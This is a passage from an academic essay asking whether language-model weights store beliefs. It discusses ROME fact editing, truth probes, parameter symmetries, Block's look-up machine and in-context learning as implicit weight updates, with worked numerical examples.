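*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether such edits work because causal tracing finds where a fact is stored. For each fact, it compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing found little. Success depended a good deal on which layer was edited, but the tracing results for a fact did not help predict the best one.

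Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough addition at any of many layers can replace "Paris" with "Rome" further on. A successful edit at one layer therefore does not show that the fact was stored there. Causal tracing also differs from editing because it restores activations to find where information passes during a run, while an edit changes weights.

Models also differ in where they recall facts. In most Qwen models, early attention stages matter most, and a general theory that a transformer's beliefs are in its middle feed-forward layers would have to explain why.

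The edits also cover less than a belief would. Chalmers notes that the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Judging by the formula for the edit, this may be because the change has its full effect when the block receives h*, the list for the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", and the reversed prompt does not contain those words. Facts that developers add by ordinary further training can show the same one-way pattern. Edits also seem sensitive to wording as well as meaning, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

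A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally name it when asked about towers in Rome. If an unedited model can recall the city from the tower and the tower from the city, it must have more than one way to retrieve the fact, and the edit may have changed only one of them. This resembles the view that people store beliefs in separate fragments, some of which contain copies of the same belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, the edited model would be an in-between case because it would have only some of a believer's dispositions.

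### How much the weights can hold

Other research measures how much a model stores, but not where. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As they added data, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

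Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier trained models on invented biographies and found that a model can store about 2 bits of such facts per weight if it sees each fact often enough. They counted only knowledge a model could use to answer questions, which is closer to belief than the ability to reproduce a random string.

Picking one capital out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. At these rates, the capital of France would use the capacity of two to four weights. But the rates are averages over a whole network, so they do not show that any particular two to four weights contain the fact. The same holds for Network A, which used 73 adjustable numbers to learn sixteen true-or-false verdicts, or at most 16 bits. That is less than a quarter of a bit per number, so storing each verdict in its own weight would leave most of the network unused.

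### Looking for truth in the activations

We can ask whether a model's activations mark a sentence as true while the model processes it, instead of looking for stored facts. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier that receives only the activations, like the one in the opposite-day experiment. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the position from its activations. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece on one square white, the network made moves that suited the altered position.

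This weakens one objection to activation patterns, raised by Ramsey and colleagues, that a network has at most one pattern at a time. A pattern can have parts that represent different things, and in the Othello network an experimenter can change one of those parts. Another study in Chalmers's survey recovered whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Its probes first identify names and countries, then match each name to its country using a part of the activations where connected items have similar values.

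A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model believes anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation gives mostly correct verdicts on matters where the model should have true beliefs. | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true. |
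| Coherence | The verdicts respect logic, cover combinations of sentences and survive rewording. | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects. | A probe that works for cities also works for numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in producing its output. | Marking "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false makes the model choose a newspaper in the rain. |

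High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, although the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only whether a subject and a description belong together would score about this low. If it was right about 80 percent of plain sentences, it would be wrong about 80 percent of their negations, and so right half the time on an equal mix.

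Coherence alone is also not enough to identify a belief. Burns and colleagues searched for a representation that assigns opposite values to a sentence and its negation, without using any information about which sentences are true. But many properties besides truth roughly fit this description, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in some imaginary world. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained this way also handled negation poorly.

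When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, the evidence for uniformity was weak. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false sentences could differ even between plain and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein do not treat this as decisive, because researchers may learn to predict where a model represents the truth of different kinds of sentence. For instance, probes for more complex sentences work better in later layers, perhaps because a model evaluates "A and B" only after evaluating A and B.

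Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four criteria and get more favourable results. They trained simple probes on the running list that the layers add to and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism.

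The moderate result on coherence matters most, because the early probes failed on that criterion. The result on uniformity needs some care, because a probe trained on many subjects can find a direction that they share, but the model might also represent the truth of sentences about cities in another way. The evidence of use is stronger, because it comes from changing the activations and seeing what the model does.

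All these probes detect what happens when a model processes a particular sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the activations and do not require them to persist in any particular way when training changes the weights. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) state in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* that the beliefs they study are representations that emerge in response to an input, which the older debate would call occurrent states.

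Some of the results are still evidence about the weights. A probe that reads the position on the Othello board detects something the network has just worked out from the moves in the context. When "Paris is the capital of France" appears alone, the context doesn't show whether it is true, so a model that marks it as true must get that information from its weights. But the probe would give the same verdict if the model worked out the answer, as it might with "Seven is larger than two".

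### Comparing the network with a table

Network A has sixteen binary inputs, which allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, so a list with a verdict for each combination would give the same answers as the network. The list would meet the demand for separate parts better than the network does. "Dogs have fur" would have its own entry, which we could delete without changing any other, and each answer would come from a single entry. Yet the list seems less like a believer than the network does, because changing its entry for "Dogs have fur" would never affect its other answers, whereas a person who gives up a belief usually revises others that depend on it.

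A list would also leave nothing for a probe to find between reading an entry and giving the answer. The success of probes and interventions therefore shows that a language model does not produce its answers by looking up separate entries. But a rule for moving between contexts can also build and use temporary representations, so this success does not show that the weights hold beliefs.

Measurements of capacity would be the same whether we call the weights a rule or a store. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight can be read as a measure of how many different tables training could produce, if the weights are a rule, or of how much information the model can hold, if they are a store.

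The edits are more informative. If the weights were a list of rows, changing the row for "The Eiffel Tower is in" would not change the travel advice. But a compact rule also lets one change affect many rows, as in the toy model, and nobody would call either of that model's two weights a belief. If the weights were a store of beliefs, an edit should change the rows that bear on the same fact, in any wording and in either direction, and few others. A compact rule does not predict this pattern. The change in the travel advice fits it, but the unchanged answer about towers in Rome does not.

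## Different weights, same function

ROME alters a model's weights to change its answers. Many other changes to the weights, some of them drastic, leave every answer unchanged. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry of the network's parameters. These symmetries limit what we can equate with a model's weights, whether we take the weights to be a rule or a store of beliefs.

### Reordering, rescaling and mixing

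The simplest symmetry is reordering the hidden units, the units between a network's input and its output. In a transformer's feed-forward stage, unit i has incoming weights kᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, and the stage adds up the contributions f(kᵢ · x)vᵢ. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so we can reorder the units without changing the output if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together. There are n! ways to order n units, or about 10⁹³⁸¹ for the 3,072 units in one of GPT-2's feed-forward stages.

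Some networks also allow rescaling, depending on the fixed curve f. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's function.

Both changes are easy to check on a network with two hidden units and one input, f(x) = 3·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 2):

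| Version | Formula | Hidden units at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3·ReLU(x + 1) − 1·ReLU(2x − 2) | 3 and 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 3 |
| Reordered | −1·ReLU(2x − 2) + 3·ReLU(x + 1) | 2 and 3 | −2 + 9 = 7 | 3 |
| Second unit rescaled by 10 | 3·ReLU(x + 1) − 0.1·ReLU(20x − 20) | 3 and 20 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 3 |

The outputs agree for every other x too, by the two general rules. The activations differ, since the second hidden unit is 2 in the original and 20 in the rescaled version.

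Which weight changes preserve a network's function depends on its activation function. The S-shaped curve tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, which allows reordering units but not rescaling their weights.

Attention has symmetries of its own. For each head, one block of weights W_Q turns a token's list x into a query and another block W_K turns a token's list y into a key. The head uses only their dot product, so we can double every query and halve every key without any effect. More generally, we can mix the numbers in each query with any invertible matrix S, provided that we undo the mixing in the keys. We replace W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K, and the dot product becomes

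yᵀW_KᵀS⁻¹SW_Qx = yᵀW_KᵀW_Qx,

as before. Only the product W_KᵀW_Q matters. The same is true of the values, which the head multiplies by a further output block W_O before it adds the result to the activations. There only the product W_O W_V matters.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates how much the attention weights can vary without changing the output. In a standard layer with H heads, a fraction 1/(2H) of the adjustable directions in these weights has no effect. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, so the fraction is 1/24, or about 4 percent. These directions are coordinated changes to multiple weights whose effects cancel out. Changing a single weight usually does change the output, so we cannot pick out a particular 4 percent of the weights as unused.

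Key biases, however, are specific weights that we can change without changing the model's function. They are constants that some models add to every key. For a given query, a key bias raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the attention proportions α unchanged. Morrow shows that key biases therefore never have any effect. GPT-2 has 768 of them in each of its twelve layers, so 9,216 of the numbers in its weight file could take any value without changing its output.

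Many recent models have less freedom of this kind because they use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that with these encodings, most choices of S no longer cancel. For a head whose queries contain 64 numbers, the freedom in S shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64, while the freedom in the values stays the same.

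These results concern the mathematical function. A real computer rounds as it calculates, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a reordered model might occasionally choose a different token.

### Are there other symmetries?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for parameter symmetries in 1990 with the exchange of hidden units. He and his colleagues later showed that, for layered networks with tanh units, exchanges and sign flips generate all the analytic symmetries. These are roughly the smooth transformations that leave the network's function unchanged for every setting of the weights.

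In 1992, Héctor Sussmann asked about particular networks instead. If two networks compute the same function, must some combination of exchanges and sign flips turn one into the other? Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates his answer. For networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units, it is yes, as long as neither network has a redundant unit. A unit is redundant if

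- its outgoing weight is 0,
- its incoming weight is 0, so that its output is constant,
- another unit has the same incoming weight and bias, or
- another unit has the same incoming weight and bias with both signs reversed.

A network with n units and no redundancy therefore has exactly 2ⁿ · n! equivalent settings of its weights. That is 8 settings for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

Redundant units add infinitely many more equivalent weight settings. If two units are copies of each other, for example, we can shift any amount of outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts proves that, with redundant units, a continuous path connects any two equivalent settings, and the function stays the same along it. If at least half of the units are redundant, seven straight segments are enough. The weights could change a lot along such a path while every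 row of the machine table stayed fixed.

The theorem does not fully carry over to ReLU networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known results and describes hidden symmetries that no reordering or rescaling can produce. For example, the unit ReLU(0·x + b) outputs 0 whether b is 0 or −1.

For a single attention layer, Tran and colleagues prove that the known symmetries are the only ones for nearly all settings of the weights, with or without rotary encodings. Nobody has a similar theorem for whole transformers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the question open for deep networks with ordinary attention, and *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) says it is an open question which symmetries exist, and how many, for neural networks in general. There may therefore be more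 symmetries than the ones we know of. A philosophical argument from these symmetries doesn't need a complete list, because one alternative setting of the weights is enough.

### Aligning separately trained networks

If two developers train the same design from different random starting weights, the trained weights look unrelated when we compare them number by number. Some of the difference might be only in the order of the units, because unit 5 in one network may compute the same thing as unit 812 in the other.

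Researchers test this idea by averaging. They first apply symmetries to network B to bring it as close as possible to network A, which does not change what B computes. Then they mix the two sets of weights in various proportions t and measure the loss L of the mixtures. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B).

A barrier of 0 means that no mixture does worse than we would expect from the two originals.

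In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reduced the barrier between separately trained ResNets, a type of image-recognition network, to zero just by reordering units. They argued that, after reordering, good weight settings often lie in a single region of low loss, or nearly so, but they also gave a counterexample where this fails.

Reordering is not enough for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a further symmetry of the running list of activations to which every layer adds its output. One can rotate this list, as one might turn the axes of a graph, and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. They trained two small six-layer GPT-2-style models. Mixing the weights directly gave a barrier of 4.35. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, this means the correct next token got about 77 times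 less probability, on a geometric average. Allowing only reorderings of the running list lowered the barrier to 1.58, and allowing rotations lowered it to 0.41, or about 1.5 times less probability. For vision transformers, which classify images, the same method lowered the barrier from 1.69 to zero on one standard image set.

Tran and colleagues reset and retrained different parts of transformers, then tried to align the resulting models. This worked reliably when they reset only the first attention layer. When they reset the whole model, alignment worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet and three large text collections. They point out that a failed search doesn't prove that no good alignment exists, since there is no general way to check whether an alignment is the best one.

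These experiments weaken Ramsey and colleagues' argument that networks can store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature a theory could describe. Network A's four hidden units can come in 24 orders, and a weight-by-weight comparison with Network B that ignores this will exaggerate the difference. According to a theorem in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two networks behave identically, then under standard assumptions an invertible linear map plus a shift turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. A linear probe that reads a property from one network's final layer can therefore be adjusted to read it from the other's. But ordinary pairs of models do not behave identically, and a low barrier shows only that their mixtures predict text well, which does not establish that the two models agree about dogs.

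### Why a belief is not a set of weight values

A machine table is defined by its transitions. Suppose the belief that Paris is the capital of France were identical with certain weights having certain values. We can rescale the weights so that every query doubles and every key halves. Each context still leads to the same next contexts with the same probabilities, so the machine table is the same, and on the machine-state theory so are the model's mental states. But many of the weights have changed, so the belief cannot have been identical with their having those values.

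This applies Putnam's argument about pain in mammals and octopuses to two copies of one model. The argument rests on multiple realizability, the claim that the same mental state can be physically realized in different ways. The usual examples rely on guesses about what animals or Martians feel. With weights, we can prove that the two systems have the same table, though we still have to assume that having the same table is what matters.

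The argument rules out only the crudest form of the store reading, on which a belief is identical to the specific weight values. A belief could still be identical to some property that all the equivalent settings share, such as the product W_KᵀW_Q in the attention head, which stays the same when the queries are doubled and the keys are halved. A reductionist could also identify the belief with one set of values in this model and another set in that one, just as temperature is one thing in a gas and something else in a plasma. The argument is also compatible with the view that weights store beliefs, since books contain sentences even though the same sentence can be printed in a different typeface.

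### Equal products that learn differently

Two networks that compute the same function can still learn differently. A simple example is the network f(x) = a·b·x, which has one input and two weights. It computes f(x) = x whether (a, b) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), because the product of the weights is 1 in both cases.

Now we train both versions for one step on the example x = 1, for which the correct output is 2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(2 − ab)², and the step size η is 0.01. Each weight changes by η times the error times the other weight:

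a ← a + η(2 − ab)b
b ← b + η(2 − ab)a

The error is 1 in both cases, so the results are:

| Start (a, b) | After one step | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | 1 | 1.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.001, 0.2) | 1 | 2.00 |

The second network has learned the example almost perfectly, while the first has barely moved and needs about 130 steps to reach a product of 1.99. Multiplying out the updated weights shows why. With an error of 1, the product grows by η(a² + b²) plus a tiny remainder, and a² + b² is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. The second network's advantage depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.02, its product would jump to 3.00 and be as wrong as before, while the first network would keep improving slowly.

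Zhao and colleagues explain that settings with the same loss can have different gradients, so training can take them along different paths. They also explain that training with very small steps preserves certain quantities. In our example, one of these is a² − b², which starts at 0 for (1, 1) and at 99.99 for (10, 0.1). No output of either network depends on it, but it persists through training and affects how fast the outputs change.

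A person's readiness to change her mind is usually easier to detect. If two people think a shop closes at six, but only one would give up the belief at the first contrary report, we would expect the other to bet more on it or sound more certain. By contrast, our two networks give the same output for every input until somebody trains them.

The example shows that equivalence depends on which inputs the table covers. If the only inputs are values of x, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) realize the same table. If training examples also count as inputs and the weights as part of the state, the two settings lead to states with different outputs, so by Block and Fodor's strict criterion they are states of different types. This does not restore the identity between beliefs and particular weight values, because different weights can also learn identically. The settings (0.1, 10) and (−10, −0.1) learn exactly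 as (10, 0.1) does, and in larger networks too, ordinary gradient descent treats a reordered network just like the original at every step.

### Block's look-up machine

In all the cases so far, the two networks work in much the same way. Block's most famous example, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, is an imaginary machine that would converse as sensibly as a person but work very differently. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

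Block uses the machine to defend what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave the same way in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Block does not require the processing to resemble ours. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours, he writes, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were not intelligent.

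A look-up version of a language model would store the next-token distribution for every possible context. The table would be too large to fit in the universe, but the argument only needs it to be possible in principle. If contexts are the states, the look-up version has the same machine table as the transformer. A machine-state theorist who considers only this table must say that the two have the same mental states. But a context is only a record of inputs and outputs. Block describes a behavioural disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of conditionals that link inputs to outputs, and a table of contexts is little more than that. A functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism therefore has to look at what happens between the context and the next token.

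The difficulty is how closely to look. We can compare a transformer with four alternatives at three levels of detail:

| What has to match | Units reordered | Queries and keys mixed | Extra units that cancel out | Look-up machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next-token distribution for every context | same | same | same | same |
| Whole patterns of activation, paired one to one | same | same | usually different | different |
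| Each number in the pattern, paired separately | same | usually different | different | different |

The bottom row is close to Chalmers's account of implementation, which requires each component of a state to have its own physical region. After we mix the queries with a matrix S, a number that used to occupy one place corresponds to a combination of numbers in several places. At this level, the model with mixed queries implements a different automaton, even though every attention proportion is the same. A belief about Paris seems unlikely to depend on this difference.

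Parts that don't affect the output are a problem for the middle row. We could add two copies of the unit ReLU(x) to our two-unit network, with outgoing weights 5 and −5. At x = 2 they contribute 10 and −10, and they cancel for every other input too. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how misleading such additions can be. They study representational geometry, the similarity of a network's hidden activations for each pair of inputs, which researchers often use to infer what a brain or a network is computing. Two ReLU networks with the same function can have almost uncorrelated geometries, and adding units that cancel can make a network's geometry resemble that of a network with a different function. With enough extra units, the possible range of resemblance to a given target no longer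 depends on the network's function.

A probe on such a network could find a representation of something that never affects an answer. This supports Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a representation before we count it as belief-like. Theiss and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which is to compare only the equivalent networks with the smallest total squared weights. Under certain conditions, the idle units then disappear from the geometry, and the remaining geometry is unique, with each feature counting in proportion to its contribution to the function. Developers often penalize large weights in training, which may push real networks in this direction, though the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

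Gualtiero Piccinini's distinction between different mechanisms and variants of one mechanism helps to locate the right level. He reserves "multiple realizability" for different mechanisms, such as a spring mousetrap and a glue trap. Two corkscrews that both work with a screw and a lever are variants of one mechanism. Reordered and rescaled networks are like the corkscrews, while the transformer and the look-up machine are more like the two traps.

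Psychology can ignore differences of the first kind. It must also allow some of the second kind, or Block's Martians would have no beliefs. So an unusual mechanism alone can't disqualify the look-up machine. The machine plausibly fails to qualify because nothing in it is a common cause of its answers about a single fact. Each answer has its own entry, as in the list of verdicts that matched Network A. The functionalist definition with the states F₁ and F₂ already requires such a common cause, because the same F₁ has to combine with different questions about P. Reordering a network's units or mixing its queries does not remove that cause.

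It is less clear whether the role of a belief should include how the system would respond to training. In people, being ready to revise a belief seems to be part of holding it, and the mechanism that revises it is part of the person. Whether the two settings of a and b differ in this way depends on the training program, which is outside the network. Under gradient descent, one setting learns the example at once and the other learns it slowly. Natural gradient descent, which measures each step by its effect on the outputs, would change the outputs of both by nearly the same amount if the steps were small.

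## Learning from the context as a change of weights

A few examples in the prompt can make a frozen model much better at a task. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, asked a GPT model with 1.3 billion weights whether sentences were positive or negative. On one standard test, it was right 70.5 percent of the time with no examples in the prompt and 92.7 percent with up to 32. The weights are the same in both cases, so the improvement has to come from the activations.

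Some researchers argue that the model nevertheless behaves as if the examples had trained it. Two different sets of weights can compute the same function, and on this view one set can also behave like many others, depending on what the model has just read. If so, it may matter less than it seemed whether a fact is in a model's weights or its context.

### One training step by attention

The claim is easiest to prove for a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get its prediction, w · x. Suppose we have two examples, the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (0, 1) with target −1, and we want a prediction for the query (3, 1).

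One route is to train the model. We start with w = (0, 0) and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Every prediction is 0 at the start, so the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

With η = 1, the new weights are 2 · (1, 0) − 1 · (0, 1) = (2, −1). The prediction for the query is (2, −1) · (3, 1) = 6 − 1 = 5.

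The other route is linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the exponential and without the division that makes the proportions add up to 1. We use each example's input as a key, its target as a value, and the new input x as the query. Each value then counts in proportion to the match between its key and the query:

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x) = 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5.

The two routes agree for any examples and any query, because

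(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

On the left, we combine the examples into weights before the query arrives. On the right, we compare the query with each example and never compute (2, −1).

A single step fits these examples perfectly only because their inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose the second example instead has input (1, 1) and target 1. The weights (2, −1) still fit both examples and predict 5 for the query. But one step from zero now gives 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1) = (3, 1), which predicts 10. Linear attention over the same examples also gives 10.

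### What small transformers learn to do

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights with which a linear attention layer carries out such a step. (They average the loss over the examples, so with two examples their step size must be 2 to give our result.) To test whether training would find similar weights, they trained a single layer on a stream of new problems, each with ten examples of a randomly chosen linear rule. The trained layer did exactly as well as one gradient step, and its predictions were almost the same. When they mixed its weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for rescaling, the loss stayed the same.

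The layer's own weights, θ, are the same for every problem, while a second set, w, depends on the examples in the context. In training, the layer learned a way of learning from examples, and θ contains nothing about the particular rule behind the ten examples in this context. This fits the reading of frozen weights as a rule for moving between states.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with ordinary attention and up to sixteen layers on sequences of forty examples, then compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalizing large weights. With eight or more layers, the predictions matched ordinary least squares, which finds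 the weights with the smallest total squared error. In our example with the input (1, 1), least squares gives (2, −1) and the correct prediction of 5.

They also trained probes on the activations. The probes could read the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from around the seventh layer, and the least-squares weights from around the twelfth. So these transformers seem to compute something like (2, −1) after all and represent it in their activations. The evidence is preliminary, because the experimenters did not alter these activations to see whether the predictions would change accordingly.

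Later work disputes which algorithm the transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the prompts came from a different distribution. A real least-squares procedure would not fail that way, since it works for any numbers. But the single linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained still matched gradient descent on inputs of a different size, so the answer may well depend on the network. A network can also match an algorithm closely on the problems it was trained for without carrying out that algorithm.

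### Do pretrained language models do the same?

All of these transformers trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model trains on text. Dai and colleagues extended the idea to language models, again by simplifying attention to its linear form. The examples then contribute ΔW q to the attention result for a query q, where ΔW is the sum of each example token's value multiplied by its key. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has the same effect on this simplified layer as adding ΔW to a weight matrix.

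They then compared two GPT models on six classification tasks, once with examples in the prompt and once after fine-tuning on the same examples. The prompted models correctly answered more than 85 percent of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. They also measured the cosine between the shifts that prompting and fine-tuning caused in each attention layer's output, which is 1 if the shifts point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model, compared with almost 0 for random shifts.

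Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, show that this measure is misleading. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, so subtracting left part of the original output in both shifts. With this scaling, two shifts of unrelated random noise can score 0.25. Without it, untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples in their prompts, scored about as high as trained ones.

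Deutch and colleagues also point out that in training, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, whereas in a forward pass an early layer receives nothing from later ones. They devised a kind of gradient descent that updates each layer using only a prediction made from that layer's own output. On most of their measures, it resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did, but the scores were still low.

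Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) give the most thorough criticism in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They distinguish between the claim that some possible transformer learns from its context by gradient descent and the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such transformers. The constructions prove only the first. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the constructed query and key weights would be more than 99.99 percent zeros, while the real ones are far less sparse. This sparsity argument is weaker than it looks, because a transformer's symmetries let us convert weights that are mostly zeros into equivalent weights with hardly any.

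Shen and colleagues' argument about order is better. The sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the same in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output depends on the order of the examples in its prompt. The result of training on one example at a time also depends on order. In our second problem, a step on (1, 0) followed by a step on (1, 1) gives the weights (1, −1) and a prediction of 2, while the reverse order gives (2, 1) and a prediction of 7. But they tested training methods of this kind too, and in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than any of them.

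Finally, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they otherwise put in its prompt, and compared the fine-tuned model's ten most likely next tokens with the prompted model's. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. They trained for up to 200 passes over the examples and could try only a few choices of which weights to update, so a more limited equivalence might still hold, and they conclude that the question is open.

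Wrong labels raise a further doubt. If we reverse both targets in our first problem, gradient descent predicts −5 instead of 5. Language models have not always responded like that. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which random labels hardly reduced accuracy and another in which larger models did learn from switched labels. A model that ignores the labels is presumably using the examples to recognize a task that its weights already let it do. In that case, the comparison with training is rather misleading.

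### An exact patch for one query

Dherin and colleagues also prove an equivalence that does not depend on linear attention, on regression problems or on how anyone trained the network. It concerns an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first block of weights is W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query token when some part of the context is missing, and let a + δ be its output with the full context. The feed-forward network with full context therefore starts by computing W(a + δ). We can get the same result without the missing part if we add to W the patch

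ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Multiplying the patch by a gives exactly Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), and everything after this point is also the same. The patch has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single list, here aᵀ. Of all the changes to W that produce this match, it is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

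For example, suppose that W keeps the first of two numbers unchanged and doubles the second. At the query token, attention gives (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. With the context, the network computes W(2, 1) = (2, 2). Here Wδ = (0, 2) and ‖a‖² = 4, so the patch adds the first input number to the second output number. The patched W therefore turns (2, 0) into (2, 2), the same output that the original W gives with the context.

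Suppose a second query token has the same context, and attention gives (0, 2) without the context and (0, 3) with it. The network with context computes (0, 6). The patched W gives (0, 4), the same as before the patch, because the first input number is 0. The second query therefore needs a different patch. In general, a and δ both depend on the query token, so the same context corresponds to a different change of weights for each query.

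The formula is a special case of the one for ROME, the method used to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Setting both h* and u to a, and the desired output v* to W(a + δ), gives this patch. ROME changes the stored weights, whereas Dherin and colleagues call their change implicit because the computer never calculates it during normal use. Applying it would be a different computation with the same output.

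Most transformers also add the attention output directly to the feed-forward output, so a second patch has to add δ to a bias there. With both patches in every layer, the equivalence holds for the whole stack. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to designs without such biases, including Llama, Gemma and mixture-of-experts models. They asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then reproduced the forecast one token at a time, using patched models that received none of the preceding text. Every token matched the original with 32-bit numbers, and 87.5 percent matched with 16-bit numbers. Calculating the patches more carefully raised the 16-bit figure to 100 percent.

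Calculating each patch requires first running the original model with the full context and recording every layer's output, so the patches do not replace reading the prompt. Each token also needs a new set of patches.

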